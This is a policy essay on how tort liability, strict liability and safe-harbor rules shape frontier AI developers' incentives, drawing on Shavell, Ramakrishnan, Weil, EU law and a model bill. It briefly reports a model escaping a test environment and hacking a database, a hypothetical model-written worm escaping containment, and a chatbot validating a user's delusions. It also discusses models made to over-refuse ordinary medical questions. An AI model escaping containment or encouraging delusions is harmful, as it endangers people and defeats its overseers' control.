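# Liability exposure as a means of turning AI developers toward supporting safety rules

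## What liability is and how it might change an AI company's interests

Tort liability is the duty to pay for harm that one has wrongfully caused to others. Victims enforce it through private lawsuits. It applies to drivers, hospitals and chemical plants, and by default to companies that develop artificial intelligence. Liability compensates victims and gives companies that expect to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them. Some people in AI policy also hope that companies facing very large damages might come to favor safety standards, insurance and legal protections tied to good conduct, because these would lower the companies' own costs. But such companies might also ask lawmakers to excuse them from paying.

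The question matters most for frontier developers and catastrophic harm. Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Catastrophic harm means mass death or damage of about a billion dollars or more.

### One accident, three kinds of claim

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company whose researchers, while assessing a new model, prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and causes heavy property damage. Their case can be extended so that some of the machines run hospital equipment and patients die. Those patients never used the model or agreed to its terms of service.

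In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped a contained test environment and hacked another company's database. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) treats the incident as the first known case of its kind.

The families' most natural claim is negligence, under which a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. A company owes that care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk of physical injury or property damage, so it doesn't matter that the patients were strangers to the company. The families would have to show that the containment fell below a reasonable standard. If the company broke a safety statute, courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of carelessness, and they give nearly as much weight to evidence that a company didn't follow industry practice. The families would also have to prove causation by tracing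 the deaths to this worm and the worm to this model, and by showing, as an essay in Noema stresses, that the precaution the company skipped would have prevented the harm.

The company holds most of the evidence on these points. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that AI laboratories disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to establish liability reliably. Ramakrishnan is less pessimistic and thinks that when a model behaves outrageously, plaintiffs will probably find enough evidence to reach a jury. But finding it costs money, which lowers the settlement they can expect and may deter them from suing. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that a plain malfunction should be enough by itself to get a case to the jury. American courts have a similar rule for defective products, but they have not yet adopted one for AI models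 in negligence cases.

A claim under products liability, the body of rules on harm from defective products, would probably fail in the worm case even if the model was defective, because the company had not sold or distributed it. Ramakrishnan points out that products liability does not cover harm from models that a company uses only internally, from stolen models or from many open-source releases. Where it does apply, families would have to show a defect in the model's design, its manufacture or the information that came with it, the three types that LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) lists. The advantage for families is that they would not need to prove carelessness for some defects. For others the test is close to negligence, and the mix varies from state to state.

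The families' last option is strict liability, which makes a defendant pay however careful it was. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. The families would still have to prove causation, and they would have to persuade a judge that frontier AI development is abnormally dangerous. Judges weigh the size of the risk, how far reasonable care can reduce it, the activity's value to society and how common it is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier development could conceivably qualify, but they note that courts rarely add new activities and usually refuse to apply the rule to dangerous objects after a sale. The limit on sold objects wouldn't apply to the worm, because the model was still in the laboratory. But if decent containment would have stopped the worm, the case looks like ordinary negligence.

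Under any of these rules, damages normally match the victims' losses. Courts can award punitive damages, which exceed the loss in order to punish or deter, only within narrow limits. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a proponent's case for stronger liability, identifies those limits and the need to prove negligence as the two main shortcomings of current law.

### From lawsuits to lobbying

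The claim that liability could turn developers toward safety rules has three links.

1. The threat is credible: the company believes it would really have to pay if its model caused a catastrophe.
2. That belief changes how much care the company takes.
3. It also changes which laws the company supports.

A company's care in preventing harm can change independently of its political support for safety rules. A company might strengthen its containment and still lobby against any law that requires containment. It might also endorse a law that requires only what it already does, without changing its practices.

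The threat of liability may not be credible. A company cannot pay out more than it has. One with $50 billion in assets loses $50 billion whether its model does $50 billion of damage or $500 billion, and lawyers call such a company judgment-proof for the excess. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes find ways to limit damages they regard as enormous or indeterminate, and that a claim can take years to reach judgment. Still, companies will pay just to avoid a long and expensive lawsuit.

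It is hard to tell how much liability makes AI companies more careful. Ramakrishnan writes that much of the industry takes some of these risks seriously, "perhaps partly because of its exposure to tort liability", citing Anthropic, which in April 2026 held back a model because of its hacking ability. "Perhaps partly" seems about right, since companies also have reputations to protect. Liability can also make a company less careful in one respect. A plaintiff may later show a jury the company's internal study of a danger, and Ramakrishnan warns that developers may respond by investigating and disclosing less.

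Liability exposure can affect a company's view of legislation partly because of how courts decide what "reasonable care" means. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey discuss this in a 2024 primer for the research institute RAND, whose findings barnoldlaw (2024) reproduces in *AI Liability*. When most of an industry takes a precaution, skipping it becomes strong evidence of negligence. A careful developer that publicizes its methods, or gets an industry body to adopt them, therefore increases its careless rivals' legal risk. It also gets a clearer idea of what a jury will expect.

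But a safety rule can also add to a company's exposure. Breaking the rule helps plaintiffs, while obeying it usually does not protect the company, because courts treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient unless the legislature has provided otherwise. An exposed company therefore has good reason to seek protection from the legislature. It could ask for a safe harbor, which reduces or removes liability for companies that meet stated safety conditions. It could also ask for immunity, which protects it from suit and requires little or no safety conduct in return. Exposure alone does not make the safe harbor more attractive, and immunity requires less of the company. Any argument that exposure leads developers to support safety rules has to explain why a company would choose the safe harbor over immunity.

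The best evidence that a company supports safety rules would be its backing for binding standards that burden it. Accepting outside audits in return for a safe harbor would also count, if the company can fail the audit and lose the protection. Buying insurance is weaker evidence. LawAI observes that liability rules create the demand for insurance in many industries, so buying it suggests that the company takes the threat of liability seriously. It is little evidence of support for safety rules unless the company also backs an insurance mandate, which would legally require everyone in the industry to carry a stated amount of cover.

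Lobbying for immunity would count against the claim. So would lobbying for federal law that preempts, or displaces, state liability law without imposing comparable duties. A company can also shift the risk to other firms by writing contracts that make its customers pay, putting dangerous work in a thinly funded subsidiary, or promoting an exclusive liability rule that places the whole burden on someone else. Silence is harder to interpret, but persistent silence also counts against the claim, because a company with a strong interest in safety rules ought to be asking for them.

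In practice, a safe harbor and an immunity differ in degree. A bill that protects any company with a published safety policy is close to an immunity if every large developer already publishes one.

### What developers face in the United States

Negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today, according to Ramakrishnan. They have no general protection from liability. As Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out, Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not address software in general.

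No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, so whether an AI model is a "product" remains unsettled. Plaintiffs are now raising the question in suits over chatbots. In one of these, *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in California in December 2025, the victim was not the user. The complaint alleges that a chatbot validated a man's delusions about his mother, whom he then killed.

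Exposure for misuse is less certain still. Suppose a criminal had used a released model to write the worm. Most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's wrongdoing if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. Some require that the wrongdoing was especially easy to foresee, and others reject such claims altogether, as some have done in suits against gun manufacturers. The RAND primer notes that developers' own public discussion of misuse, and their precautions against it, help to show that they foresaw it.

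In negligence law, the duty of care covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. A shop that lost a week's trade because of the worm, but suffered no property damage, might recover nothing.

The same primer suggests that this uncertainty could make some developers too cautious and lead others to ignore the risk. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law American courts often follow, has begun a project on civil liability for AI. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names Mark Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan as its reporters, the scholars who draft the text. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for frontier models but concedes that most scholars of AI liability have preferred something stricter. Legislators could also settle the rules by statute. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*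 describes a Rhode Island bill that would do so for injuries to non-users.

### What developers face in the European Union

European law is about to become stricter for software. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. A recent correction to the text settled that date, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the old rules unless they are substantially modified, for example by a software update, in which case the law treats them as new.

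The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Any individual injured by a defective product can claim compensation, even if they did not buy or use it. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but they do not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

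Courts must presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. They must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The claimant need not explain how the AI system works inside. The company can contest each presumption. Neither a contract nor national law may cap what the company owes.

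The directive is stricter than American law on misuse, because a criminal's part in causing the damage does not reduce the maker's liability for a defective product. It covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, but it excludes property used only for professional purposes, a limit that matters in catastrophes. In the worm case, the patients' families could claim for the deaths, but the hospital could not claim for its machines.

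Even the families might lose, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer whose model was still being tested has a strong argument on both points. The argument is less clear if a company already uses the model in its own business, because "putting into service" includes a first commercial use within the EU.

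Another defense covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of poorly understood models will be tempted to rely on it. But the directive's preamble provides that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes, and courts will have to reconcile this with the defense. Countries may exclude the defense, as Finland has long done and plans to keep doing.

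The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in force by 9 December 2026, but many will be late. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no known public progress. Covington, another law firm, listed the same three in an August update on Inside Privacy. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria still had no government bill before its parliament five days ahead of the deadline. In a country that misses the date, victims will mostly have to rely on existing national law until the new law takes effect.

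A companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier for victims to prove. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The hacking incidents of 2026 have revived the argument, which centers on harm during testing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal.

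Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament's centrist majority split over the issue that October. Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the center-right, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, already provides a full rulebook. For now, people injured by a model that escapes from a European laboratory would depend mainly on each country's fault-based liability law.

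## Strict liability or negligence when the harm exceeds what a developer can pay

Scholars of AI liability disagree most about whether a developer should pay only when it was careless (negligence) or whenever its model causes harm (strict liability). Economists compare the two rules by how each would lead a self-interested company to act. When the company can pay for any damage it might cause, both rules can produce the right amount of care, and strict liability also discourages activities that are not worth their risks. When the damage could exceed everything the company owns, strict liability loses much of its deterrent effect, while negligence keeps more of it, though less than its defenders might hope.

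### Care and scale when the company can pay

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the standard theory. In his models, a company chooses an amount x to spend on care. An accident would do harm h and has probability p(x), which falls as spending rises. Care and accidents together cost society x + p(x)h on average. To reach the efficient level of care, the company should add precautions until the next dollar spent would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

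A strictly liable company pays for its precautions and for any accident, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)h, and it chooses efficient care out of self-interest. Companies also choose efficient care under negligence if courts define reasonable care as efficient care, because a company that meets this standard pays only for its precautions, while falling short would make it liable for accidents and cost it more in total.

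The two rules differ in how much of an activity they encourage, a point central to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a release would earn a developer $40 million before safety costs, and an accident would do $10 billion of damage. Spending $20 million on containment would cut the probability of an accident from 1% to 0.5%, preventing $50 million of expected harm, so either rule leads the developer to spend the money. But $50 million of expected harm remains. Under negligence, a developer that has taken this care does not pay for that harm, so it releases the model for a profit of $20 million. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $30 million, so it holds the model back.

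In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues that courts should stop reserving strict liability for uncommon activities, because people can overdo a common activity as easily as a rare one. The restriction could matter a good deal for AI. Ramakrishnan expects a growing number of developers to be able to build models with dangerous capabilities, which would make the activity harder to call uncommon.

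Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro and a leading advocate of strict liability for frontier AI, thinks negligence fails here in a second way. Courts applying it ask which precaution the company should have added. Weil argues that if a model does harm through behavior that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, the victim loses because there is no such precaution.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that told a jury it had no way to make its model safe would risk punitive damages. In the chatbot lawsuits that Ramakrishnan reviewed, no developer had tried this defense, and all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

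This is a good answer to the claim that victims would have no case, but the two rules still differ economically. Strict liability requires the company itself to weigh the value of a release against its risks, whereas negligence requires a judge or jury to do so afterwards. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes decline to do this, because they doubt their own competence or defer to social norms and to other branches of government.

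### When the harm is larger than the company

All of this assumes that the company can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when it cannot. In one of its examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the most it can lose is $100 million. It might also spend too little on safety once the plant is running. Both problems, too much of the activity and too little care, arise because the possible harm exceeds the company's assets.

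An earlier model, in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983, published in a journal in 1984), adds the chance that nobody sues. The company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where p(x) is the probability of an accident, q is the probability of a suit, h is the harm, and y is the company's assets. If a developer has $100 billion in assets, its AI model could do $1 trillion of damage, and there is a 50% chance that victims sue, the developer will take only as much care as a $50 billion accident would warrant, one twentieth of the true size.

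Ramakrishnan applies the idea to a developer worth less than $1 trillion that is choosing between two ways of releasing a powerful model. The first carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The second is considerably more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage.

Suppose a developer worth $800 billion is choosing between two releases. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, which would do $1 trillion of harm with the first release and $5 trillion with the second. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything if either disaster happens, so its expected loss is $8 billion for both releases. The expected harm to everyone else rises from $10 billion with the first release to $50 billion with the second, but the developer bears none of the increase. It will choose the second release if that release is even slightly more profitable.

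Now suppose that courts apply negligence and would find the first release reasonable and the second careless. The first release exposes the developer to no liability, while the second still has an expected cost of $8 billion. The developer will choose the safer release unless the riskier one would earn at least $8 billion more. Negligence works better here because the developer can keep its assets after a disaster only if it took reasonable care.

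This advantage has two limits. The $8 billion is much less than the $40 billion of extra expected harm, so a developer can still gain from a careless release if it is profitable enough. The calculation also assumes that courts can distinguish a careful release from a careless one. If a jury would hold the developer liable 30% of the time after the careful release and 80% of the time after the careless one, the incentive to be careful falls from $8 billion to $4 billion. After a trillion-dollar disaster, jurors might find almost any company careless. If they would hold the developer liable 90% of the time after the careful release and 95% after the careless one, the incentive falls to $400 million. Ramakrishnan thinks insolvency weakens incentives less under negligence than under strict liability, but still severely, given litigation costs, legal uncertainty and mistakes by courts.

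The same article's second example is a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion in damage. The risk is 2% without safety measures. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, and the last two columns of the table show the average cost of each.

| Safety regime | Price | Remaining risk | Price plus expected harm to society | Price plus expected payout under strict liability |
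|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable developer picks the basic one because it minimizes the developer's own costs. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two stronger regimes, depending on how well courts' idea of reasonable care tracks the reductions in risk.

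On these figures, the incentive is large enough to make the developer comply with the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one. If courts require the advanced regime, complying costs $50 million and frees the developer from liability, which is cheaper than staying with the basic regime at $60 million. If courts require the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million, so a developer that cares only about average costs would stay with the basic regime.

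Under negligence, a company would need about $30 billion in assets before it complied with the comprehensive standard. Under strict liability, it would need $37.5 billion before it chose the same level of care. Negligence therefore works better for companies with assets between those amounts, while below $30 billion neither rule produces the care that society needs. This fits Shavell's 1986 proof that a company with few enough assets will be negligent, and that efficient care under negligence begins at a level of wealth somewhat below the harm. Statistical evidence is needed to show how far real companies behave this way.

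The ranking of the two rules also depends on whether taking care uses up a company's assets. Shavell's 1986 model assumes that it takes only effort. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence, because a company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it is partly spending money that victims would otherwise collect. This assumption is more realistic for AI developers, who pay for testing and containment in cash. However, Shavell considered the effect unimportant, and it changes the sums in the example above very little.

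Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a developer's general counsel can tell its executives that matching the industry's best testing and safeguards will give the company some protection from ruin. The lawyer cannot say this under strict liability, and Ramakrishnan expects more decisions to fall to businesspeople and programmers who may be less sensitive to the risk. Nobody has measured this effect inside AI companies. If Ramakrishnan is right, a company has more reason to care about the industry's safety standards under negligence than under strict liability.

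### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Weil accepts that no court can collect damages for the worst disasters, so he wants courts to collect earlier. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, he proposes that developers of dangerous systems be strictly liable and also pay punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have gone much worse.

The punitive award would cover harm that no lawsuit could compensate. Human extinction is the extreme case, but Weil also includes disasters that would stop the courts from working or cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Ordinary damages would cover risks below a dollar threshold, and punitive damages would cover risks above it. Weil's paper set the threshold at $1 trillion, but he understands that liability policies now top out at around $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and let a company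 show that it could insure more.

The calculation starts with the probability of the uncollectible disaster multiplied by its size. The court then spreads that amount over the accidents for which the company can pay. In its simplest form:

Punitive award = (probability of the disaster × its size) ÷ expected number of related smaller accidents

One risk Weil mentions is a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, which comes to 100 expected deaths. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the expected harm is $1 billion. (Weil notes that courts tend to use somewhat lower figures.) Suppose the same release also had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident from the same weakness. To make the developer pay $1 billion on average, the court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages when the smaller accident happened, on top of compensation for the people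 it hurt.

Weil's other example is a one in a million chance of human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that adds 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion, before counting future generations. The award after the small accident would then be $810 billion. Many developers could not pay that, so the judgment-proof problem would return. The scheme therefore works best when small, related accidents are fairly common, because each one then carries a smaller share of the total.

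Nobody knows these probabilities, and a trial would probably become a contest between expert witnesses. Weil does not think juries need to be precise. They would estimate the risk the developer should have foreseen when it trained and released this particular system, not the chance that AI in general destroys humanity. As long as their estimates are not consistently too high or too low, companies will still expect to pay roughly for the risks they take. That is reasonable if the errors are random, but for a one in a million risk nobody could detect a consistent bias, because there is no track record to compare the estimates with.

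Current law is also an obstacle, because American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits their size relative to compensation. If the small accident in the example did $50 million of damage, a $10 billion award would be 200 times that. Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts.

A more troubling objection is that companies would work to reduce small accidents but not the large risk. A developer could, for instance, block the misbehavior that ordinary users run into without changing whatever makes the model dangerous. This might even make things worse, since there would be fewer small accidents to serve as a warning.

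Weil replies that the award should depend on how closely the risk of the accident that happened is connected to the risk of catastrophe. The court would ask whether costly measures against the accident would also have made catastrophe less likely. If a model escapes from a test environment and does minor damage, stronger containment would help against both, so the award should be large. If a chatbot gives a patient bad advice about a medicine, fixing that problem may not reduce catastrophic risk, so the award should include little or nothing for that risk.

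The reply is right in principle, but courts would find it hard to apply. They would need to know which fixes address the underlying danger and which only hide it. The developer knows more about this than the jury does and has a reason to choose the cheaper fix. Weil also concedes that the scheme would deter little if executives expected few warning accidents before a catastrophe. He suggests compulsory insurance partly to cover that case, since the company would then have to satisfy an insurer before going ahead.

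### A strict-liability bill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has turned the case for strict liability into a text that a legislature could adopt. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes the model bill, which the institute released in July. The bill treats frontier AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity, but only when a model causes catastrophic harm. Any one of these would qualify:

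- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

The count can cover a single event or any 12-month period. The bill applies to general-purpose models that are trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and are powerful enough to cause harm on this scale. Only the companies that train or control such models would be strictly liable. Businesses that build on the models, universities and end users would be exempt.

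Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. A developer could not defend itself by saying the model had acted on its own. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to each one's contribution to the harm. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by that model and its derivatives.

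The bill also voids contracts that make a customer cover a frontier developer's liability, which is one way companies shift risk to others. It bars forced arbitration as well. Victims could bring class actions, and would have six years from discovering the injury to sue. State attorneys general could seek civil penalties. Existing claims for negligence and defective products would remain available.

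In the case of the escaped computer worm, the bill would help the patients' families a great deal. If the total damage passed one of the thresholds, they could win compensation even if the laboratory's containment had been excellent and the company had never sold the model. They would still have to show that this model wrote the worm.

The bill would probably have the most effect on disasters that cost more than $1 billion but less than the developer is worth. Above that range, the developer could not pay the excess, and the institute's summary lists neither punitive damages nor an insurance mandate to make up the difference. Weil's scheme depends on lawsuits after small accidents, but the bill would add nothing to a developer's liability until a catastrophe had happened. The developer would still face the prospect of paying from the start.

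### Benefits that the developer does not collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer pays for all the harm its model does but captures only part of the benefit. This objection applies even when the developer can pay in full. If a model teaches thousands of people to program, most of the value goes to them and their employers, but the developer would have to pay for the theft if one of them used the lessons to break into a cryptocurrency wallet.

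Strict liability would affect small decisions about what a model is allowed to do. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the company pays whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse too often, and some people with ordinary questions won't get answers. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the information was unjustified. The same applies to a medical chatbot that suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. Liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market or held back their production, even though the public gained far more from them than the manufacturers did.

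Shavell and Weil both take the standard economic position, which is to keep strict liability and subsidize the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy for AI development would not change the decision about the medicine. The company would still make the model refuse, because each answer would carry the same legal risk. Only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would help, and he doubts that any legislature could design one or any agency could run it.

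That argument is persuasive for everyday harms but has less force against a rule limited to catastrophes. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, one stolen wallet or one mistaken diagnosis would not make a developer strictly liable. But the 12-month period could still make developers strictly liable for some of these cases if courts added together unrelated deaths. A medical chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to 100 deaths in a year while saving many more people. A legislature could avoid this by requiring that the deaths share a common cause.

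Ramakrishnan also opposes strict liability limited to especially dangerous capabilities. The ability to attack a power grid without human help is plainly dangerous, but there is no clear line between it and the ability to find weaknesses in sophisticated code, which defenders also need. Once many models can carry out such attacks, publishing one more might help defenders more than attackers. A court applying negligence could take that into account, whereas strict liability would hold the developer liable for the attacks without crediting it for the defense. The bill doesn't need to draw a line between capabilities because it bases liability on the harm that occurred, but it would still give developers no credit for helping defenders.

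### Proving fault

The Future of Life Institute calls having to prove negligence or a defect an impossible burden, because developers hold most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan takes the problem seriously and adds that even a plaintiff with the right documents may struggle to find an expert to explain them. Many of the people who test frontier models used to work at the laboratories, may still own shares in them, and depend on their cooperation for access.

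He thinks his proposed malfunction rule would solve most of this within negligence, and he suggests several ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person had done it, such as fraud or encouraging a suicide. It could also ask whether the behavior violated users' or the public's clear expectation of safety. In a stronger version, the company would have to prove that it had been careful.

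Weil also favors strict liability because negligence requires victims to prove that a skipped precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the requirement to prove causation when whole groups of victims would otherwise have lost, most importantly in the asbestos cases, and that they tend to do so when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Under strict liability, victims would not need to present that evidence, so judges might become stricter about causation.

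The malfunction rule is in tension with his argument about insolvency. Negligence still encourages care when the harm would be catastrophic, because a careful company has a chance of escaping liability. That chance shrinks as it becomes easier for victims to win after a malfunction. Ramakrishnan says that even when the burden of proof falls on the company, it keeps some meaningful chance, "albeit small", of persuading the jury. But a small chance creates only a small incentive, as in the example of the 90% and 95% juries. Courts that adopted the stronger version of the rule for ordinary accidents might therefore want to keep the weaker one for disasters that no company could pay for.

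### What companies choose to find out

Companies' fear of creating evidence for plaintiffs is familiar from lawsuits over toxic chemicals, and Ramakrishnan considers the problem especially serious for AI. Regulators can require makers of chemicals and cars to test their products and report hazards. AI developers in the United States face little regulation of that kind. They also employ most of the people who understand the technology, so if they decide not to look for a risk, others may be unable to look for it.

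Strict liability would remove part of the problem, since a victim would no longer need to prove that the company had been careless. But the company would still have reason to worry about what its own files contain, because evidence of bad conduct would raise punitive damages and awards for suffering.

Strict liability makes matters worse in another respect, because the case then depends on whether the company's model caused the harm. Suppose a developer can either offer a model through its own servers or publish the weights. Server logs could show that a criminal used the model to plan an attack, but with published weights there may be no record. Both liability rules reward the developer for choosing the release that is harder to trace. Only negligence could also discourage this, because choosing the riskier release without a good reason could itself count as carelessness.

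Weil's punitive damages would further increase a developer's exposure, since its internal estimate of a catastrophic risk would be the obvious evidence for a very large award. His standard partly protects against deliberate ignorance, because the jury would ask what risk the developer should have recognized, and failing to look would not be an excuse. Still, a jury is much easier to persuade with a company's own memo than with an expert's opinion of what the company would have found.

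Lawsuits also reveal information. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. Plaintiffs look for such facts partly because proving fault increases what they can win. Some scholars favor negligence for this reason. But the information arrives only after someone has been hurt, and after a catastrophe it is too late to be of much use.

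Ramakrishnan suggests several laws to counter a developer's incentive to stay ignorant. A developer that lost a case could owe extra damages for failing to look for the harm, failing to disclose it, or not hiring independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not having hired such investigators. A company could also face penalties for skipping a safety measure that a comparable developer already used. These laws would make ignorance expensive, but he doubts that they would fully cancel the incentive, because someone would still have to catch the company and sue it successfully.

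### From lawsuits to prior regulation

Liability can also make a company more reckless after a disaster. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused so much harm that the eventual judgment will bankrupt it. The lawsuits will take years, and in the meantime the owners have nothing left to lose. Their best hope may be a risky project that could earn enough to save the company.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion and expects to owe $80 billion. If it does nothing, its shareholders end up with nothing. Rushing out a new model with a 10% chance of earning $100 billion would leave them with $70 billion if it succeeded, and no worse off if it failed or caused a second disaster. Finance scholars call this gambling for resurrection. A frontier developer might gamble this way by racing toward more powerful AI with fewer precautions. A negligence rule reduces the problem slightly, because the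 company might still win its case and would not want to look reckless while the jury was deciding. But Ramakrishnan thinks any exposure to liability will have some effect of this kind.

His recommendation has changed. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature, since researchers understood AI safety poorly and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet arrived. He recommended building on tort law. In the 2026 article he still thinks safety research is at an early stage, but he says the dangerous capabilities are now emerging. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks in advance, and must give government officials or independent experts the power to check that they do. He would keep negligence as a backstop in case regulators lack expertise or become too close to the industry.

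Weil's argument for putting liability at the center still has some force. Regulators have to know which precautions to require, but even the leading laboratories do not know how to make advanced systems safe. Liability leaves that problem to the companies, which have most of the expertise. Weil does not oppose safety rules, as long as they preserve victims' right to sue.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors that matter in choosing between liability and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, the first factor favors liability and the second favors regulation, at least for catastrophes.

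In the formal model that Shavell published the same year, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them. The standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability partly corrects this, because a company that knows it is unusually dangerous will do more than the standard requires. Shavell finds that using both regulation and liability is usually best, with a somewhat lower standard than if there were no liability. But if companies' assets are small enough compared with the harm, or lawsuits are unlikely enough, liability no longer leads any company to exceed the standard, and safety depends on regulation alone.

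The model therefore supports using both liability and rules set in advance for an accident that costs a large developer a few billion dollars, and relying mainly on rules for one that costs trillions. Shavell also discusses ways to increase what a company has at stake, such as making its parent company liable or requiring the company itself to hold a certain amount of assets or insurance (Shavell 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*).

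Regulation also has a gap, as Shavell pointed out in 1986. A company that follows the rules does not pay for the harm that remains, so it may still build and release more dangerous systems than it would if it had to pay for all the harm they caused.

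## When a company facing lawsuits would prefer safety rules to immunity

A company that fears lawsuits has four main political choices. It can do nothing, support a safety standard that leaves its liability unchanged, support the same standard in exchange for a safe harbor, or lobby for immunity. If it cares only about money, it will pick whichever has the lowest expected cost.

### The four options in an invented example

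Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and its models have a 1% chance each year of causing $40 billion in harm, all of which it would have to pay for. A safety standard would cost it $150 million a year and halve that chance. A safe harbor would cap damages at $10 billion for companies that meet the standard. Lobbying for immunity costs $20 million and succeeds with probability q.

| Option | Calculation | Expected yearly cost |
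|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1% × $40 billion | $400 million |
| Standard | $150 million + 0.5% × $40 billion | $350 million |
| Standard with safe harbor | $150 million + 0.5% × $10 billion | $200 million |
| Lobby for immunity | $20 million + (1 − q) × $400 million | $420 million − q × $400 million |

The safe harbor is the cheapest option unless the developer's chance of winning immunity is above 55%. Past that point, lobbying for immunity costs less than $200 million on average, and the developer prefers it. If legislators offered the standard without a safe harbor, the developer would prefer immunity once its chance of winning it passed 17.5%.

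Greater liability exposure makes the safe harbor more attractive in this example, because a company that seeks immunity and fails still faces the full risk. If the yearly chance of disaster were 2% instead of 1%, the developer would need at least a 71% chance of winning immunity to give up the safe harbor.

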